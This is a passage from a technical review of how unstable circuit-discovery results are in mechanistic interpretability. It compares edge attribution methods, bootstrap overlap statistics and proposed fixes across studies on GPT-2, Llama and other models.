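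The normal formula is also only an assumption for a single model. The paper gives a bound on its error, but with the stated constant the bound is at least 0.47, too wide to be useful for a probability between 0 and 0.5. The empirical support is better, since a test on 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset found no clear departure from a normal distribution for 412 of 435 feature pairs.

Applying these results to the components of a neural network raises another difficulty. "Income" is the same feature in every retrained credit model, but the seventeenth neuron in one network need not correspond to the seventeenth neuron in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a retrained network may use different neurons for the same function. This doesn't matter when pruning a single network. But to show that a family of models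 relies on a certain kind of component, a researcher has to train or obtain several networks and match their components by function before comparing scores.

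## How unstable scores become unstable circuits

Mistakes in the ranking matter less when pruning a network than when looking for a circuit. Swapping two components with nearly equal scores hardly affects a pruned network's accuracy. In circuit research, the list of components is the result, and it is supposed to explain how the network does a task. A new sample of prompts can change that list even when the network and the method stay the same.

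### From average scores to a list of edges

Circuit searches in language models usually score edges. Patching an edge works like patching a component, except that the activation from the corrupted prompt (the baseline) reaches only the component the edge leads to. Measuring the scores exactly takes at least one model run per edge for each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take more than three million runs.

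Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to all edges at once, using the change in the sending component's output and the gradient at the receiving component's input. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients.

The researcher then averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps only the edges with the largest averages. This cut turns small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit. Suppose the circuit may have three edges:

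| Edge | Average on first dataset | Average on second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

No average score changes by more than 0.02, but edge 4 replaces edge 3 in the circuit. The two circuits share two of the four edges that appear in either, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.5. Most search methods also discard edges that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit, so losing one edge can remove others that depended on it.

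The cut-off can change a circuit even when the scores stay the same. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computed one graph of scores for each prompt and pruned it with nine combinations of thresholds. The average overlap between the resulting edge sets was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose the combinations to prune different parts of the graph, so a slight change of threshold would probably change the circuit less.

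A cut-off can also cause errors that more data will not fix. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence about giving with the recipient's name, certain attention heads help by suppressing the giver's name. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that EAP gives these heads low scores, so a strict cut-off removes some of them. They kept the heads by using EAP only as a loose first filter and then running a slower method that optimises the set of edges as a whole. If a necessary edge always scores below the cut-off, every circuit will lack it, so the circuits can agree perfectly and still be incomplete.

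### How much edge scores vary between prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) is the most detailed study of this instability. It uses GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter on three standard tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence with the recipient's name. In the second, called Greater-Than, it reads the year something began and has to supply a later year for its end. In the third, it chooses a verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun.

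They first measured exact edge effects, which they had enough compute to do only for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's standard deviations were smaller in absolute terms than those of the exact effects, but its means were smaller by a larger factor.

Circuits are built from edge scores averaged over many prompts, and averaging reduces noise. The conclusion by Méloux and colleagues that any given edge has a low signal-to-noise ratio is therefore true for a single prompt, but not necessarily for the average. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. An edge that scores twice the threshold would almost never fall below it with errors of this size,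 but an edge only 5% above the threshold would do so in about 17% of datasets with a 5% standard error and 32% with a 10% standard error. How unstable the circuit is therefore depends on how many edges score close to the threshold.

### Overlap between circuits from resampled data

To see how the variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and repeated the full EAP-IG search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

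| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Recipient's name | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient's name | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Recipient's name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
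| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Published mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The means cover different cases because the verb-agreement prompts were not paraphrased. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, which makes bootstrapping look even worse. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement is weak evidence of stability, because that circuit has only one edge.

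Many of the other circuits are also tiny. Across the settings that Méloux and colleagues compared on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits had 3 to 33 edges. Swapping one edge in a circuit of $k$ edges lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to $(k-1)/(k+1)$. The index drops to 0.50 for three edges, 0.75 for seven, 0.94 for 33 and 0.998 for 1,000.

Circuit size also complicates the finding that circuits are less stable in the larger models. For the recipient's name, the standard settings gave 20 edges in GPT-2 small and seven in Llama-3.2-1B. If circuits keep those sizes, an overlap of 0.67 in GPT-2 small corresponds to swapping about four edges, and an overlap of 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B to swapping about three. Both models may have a similar number of borderline edges, which would make up a larger share of the smaller circuit.

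The gap between bootstrapped and new datasets is harder to explain. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, but the averages from two such samples should differ about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size. Repetition alone therefore shouldn't lower the overlap from 0.75 to 0.43.

The error rates suggest that the prompts differed between the bootstrapped and new datasets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. For Llama-3.2-1B on recipients' names, it was 66% for bootstrapped datasets and 15% for new ones. The standard settings gave an error of 65% without any resampling, so the bootstrap can't be the cause, although Méloux and colleagues interpret the high errors under bootstrapping as a failure to generalise to small changes in the data. The newly generated prompts may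 be easier or more uniform, which could also raise the overlap between their circuits.

The low bootstrap figures are still evidence of instability, although a mean overlap of 0.4 is far above chance, which is close to zero for such small circuits. The figures are weaker evidence that no unique circuit exists. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. If several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, even unlimited data would not single one out, whereas instability in an experiment may come partly from small samples or poor approximations.

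### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows the results for Greater-Than. The last column is calculated from the published sizes and overlaps. They compared the other circuits with the 28-edge circuit in the first row.

| Scoring method | Combination rule | Replacement value | Edges | Error | Edges shared with first row |
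|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 16 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 10 | 0.20 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 | 0.20 | 4 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 | 0.20 | 15 |
| Gradient at both end points | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 13 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 14 |

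The third circuit has an overlap of only 0.086 with the first. Méloux and colleagues give this as an example of how fragile circuits are, but two settings changed at once, from sum to median and from mean to corrupted activations. The two circuits also differ so much in size that their overlap would be only 0.36 even if the larger contained all of the smaller.

In the second row, changing only the replacement value removed 12 edges and added none, so the second circuit lies entirely inside the first. The third circuit can therefore share at most three edges with the second. Switching from sum to median alone leaves an overlap of at most 0.13, so the combination rule accounts for most of the change.

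The same switch had very different effects elsewhere:

| Model | Greater-Than | Recipient's name | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | at most 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The median gives a low score to edges that matter on fewer than half the prompts, so large changes in the circuit are expected where different prompts use different edges. The verb-agreement circuits barely changed, perhaps because their prompts are so uniform.

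Méloux and colleagues also corrupted inputs by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's word vectors, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. Stronger noise moves the baseline further from the prompt, so some change in the circuit is reasonable. A researcher who reports a circuit for only one noise level can't tell whether the edges matter in general or only for disturbances of that size.

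### Different circuits with the same error

Five of the seven Greater-Than circuits have an error of 0.20, although they have between 10 and 23 edges and some share very few of them. Similar deletion results from searches with different settings therefore don't show that the searches found the same components. The same was true of Yeom and colleagues' toy networks.

These five circuits may not be equally good explanations. They match to two digits on both KL divergence and error. On the recipient's-name task, the same five versions produced circuits with 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69. Such close agreement would be surprising if each circuit reproduced a substantial part of the model's behavior in its own way. It could instead mean that none of them contributes much, because the model would then behave almost as if every edge carried corrupted activations. Testing an empty circuit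 would show whether an error of 0.20 requires any of these edges, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Larger circuits provide better evidence because swapping a single edge hardly affects their overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. Its search method, ACDC, removes edges one by one when patching them changes the output by less than a threshold. The resulting circuits had 400 to 3,600 edges. Repeated searches with new prompts of the same kind still gave a mean overlap of only 0.39 in the largest model, 0.45 to 0.59 in the three middle ones and 0.80 in the smallest.

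Each of these circuits outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and in the four larger models each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In those models, the edges that appeared for most kinds of prompt were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Of the edges that appeared for only one kind, 1–2% turned up in all three repeated searches. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns edges that can be replaced by others.

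Coarser tests make this harder to see. Keeping all outgoing edges of the circuit's components, not only the selected ones, raises accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but the test then runs a much larger circuit than the one the search returned.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits that disagree. After finding one circuit for the recipient's-name task in GPT-2, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the correct name over the other name on every test prompt.

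They also found a circuit with only three edges. When they excluded any one of the three, the search found another good circuit, so no single edge was necessary.

This shows that high accuracy does not identify a unique set of edges. It is weaker evidence about how the intact model does the task, because the search optimises tens of thousands of on-off choices and could assemble a route to the answer that the full model rarely uses. With the penalty, the 4.1% measures how different two working circuits can be, not how much ordinary searches vary.

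### Better scores and separate templates

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied to an earlier version of the bootstrap study with a method called CEAP, which uses conductance instead of integrated gradients. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. CEAP divides the path from corrupted to clean prompt into steps and multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

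$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient at that point. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and to 4 in the second, while the gradient is 1 and then 0. The output rises by 3, which matches CEAP's score. EAP-IG gives 2 because it assumes that the activation changes equally in both steps. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, but EAP-IG may not.

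An experiment with CEAP and EAP-IG in four models drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. This supports the view that some instability is approximation error that better scores can reduce.

Differences between prompt templates are a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with considerable overlap within each group and almost none between them, so changing the mixture of templates can move edges across the threshold. Wu and colleagues therefore search for a separate circuit for each template, and they doubt that any single circuit can cover a task with countless possible phrasings.

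That seems to conflict with the 0.799 overlap for paraphrases, but each paraphrased dataset may have mixed several wordings in similar proportions. The averages would then agree even if the model used different edges for different prompts.

Using more prompts of the same kind should also make the circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs on the same class rose steadily with the number of images.

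### Stable circuits that are not specific

A researcher can also get stable circuits by choosing larger components, but these circuits may be less informative about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored components on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models and took the top 10% for each prompt as its circuit. They then measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons in those blocks.

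The stable circuits were largely the same for every task. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, despite their poor consistency.

Scoring methods disagreed even at the coarse level. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and the LRP-based method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. A high overlap between resampled circuits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

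### Selecting edges that survive resampling

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) builds resampling into the circuit search because an edge's average score can change sign between samples. Across ten samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on a recipient-naming task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The method computes each edge's score on ten bootstrap datasets and keeps the edge only if a confidence interval for its score excludes zero.

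They evaluated circuits of many sizes with two measures. CPR rewards circuits for performing the task well, even better than the full model, so higher is better. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. The validation scores with and without the bootstrap filter were:

| Model and task | CPR without | CPR with | CMD without | CMD with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient's name | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
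| Qwen-2.5, recipient's name | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, recipient's name | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, sometimes by a lot. On the test data, combining the filter with a better selection algorithm improved CPR in four of six cases. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure whether the filtered circuits overlapped more, so these results don't show that the filter makes circuits stable.

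The filter is also more lenient than it appears. The interval is the mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the ten bootstrap scores. But $\sigma$ already estimates the standard error of an average score, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 2 and a $\sigma$ of 2 gets an interval from 0.76 to 3.24 and could pass, but the correct interval runs from −1.92 to 5.92. More bootstrap runs would narrow the interval further without adding any data.

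Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee. They delete samples at random, rerun the search 1,000 times and keep only components that appear in nearly every run. If the method deletes each sample with probability $p$ and requires a component to appear with probability above $\tau$, the component's place in the circuit is safe against any

$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

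additions, removals or replacements of samples, with 99.9% confidence. Their usual settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, give $r = 1$. Covering ten edits at the same $\tau$ would mean deleting about 94% of the samples in each run. Larger datasets make that feasible, but the guarantee still doesn't cover a completely new dataset, where every sample may differ.

The selection seems to remove unnecessary edges. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy with 12.9% of edges instead of 30% on the recipient-name task, and 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. The gains on images are less convincing. On images from a difficult test set, accuracy rose from 7% in the full network to 94% in the certified circuits, but Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that assigns almost every image to its own class, as in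 the lemon example, would also score very well on this test.

Simple voting may provide much of the benefit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping only the edges that a majority of repeated searches selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Méloux and colleagues suggest penalising edges whose scores vary widely, but they have not tested this. Such a penalty could remove edges that matter only for some prompts. For example, an edge with effects of 0, 0, 0 and 6 on four prompts has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Subtracting half the standard deviation reduces its score to 0.2, while an edge with an effect of 1 on every prompt keeps a score of 1. The penalised edge would rank much lower, although it may be necessary for a quarter of the prompts.

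### What to report with a circuit

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report the mean overlap and the variation in error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and to test other settings and strengths of corruption.

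Of the eight combinations of model and task tested, only the one with a one-edge circuit passes the 0.8 overlap threshold under bootstrapping. A fixed threshold is also stricter for small circuits, since a seven-edge circuit falls below 0.8 after a single swap, while a 1,000-edge circuit stays above it after 111 swaps. Researchers should at least report the number of edges alongside the overlap.

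How often each edge appears would be more informative than an average overlap. Méloux and colleagues counted this for 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. In their published list, just four edges appeared in more than 80%. The most frequent, at 91.5%, was the connection from the second-to-last feed-forward block to the output. Unlike a single circuit diagram, such a list shows which edges depend on the settings.
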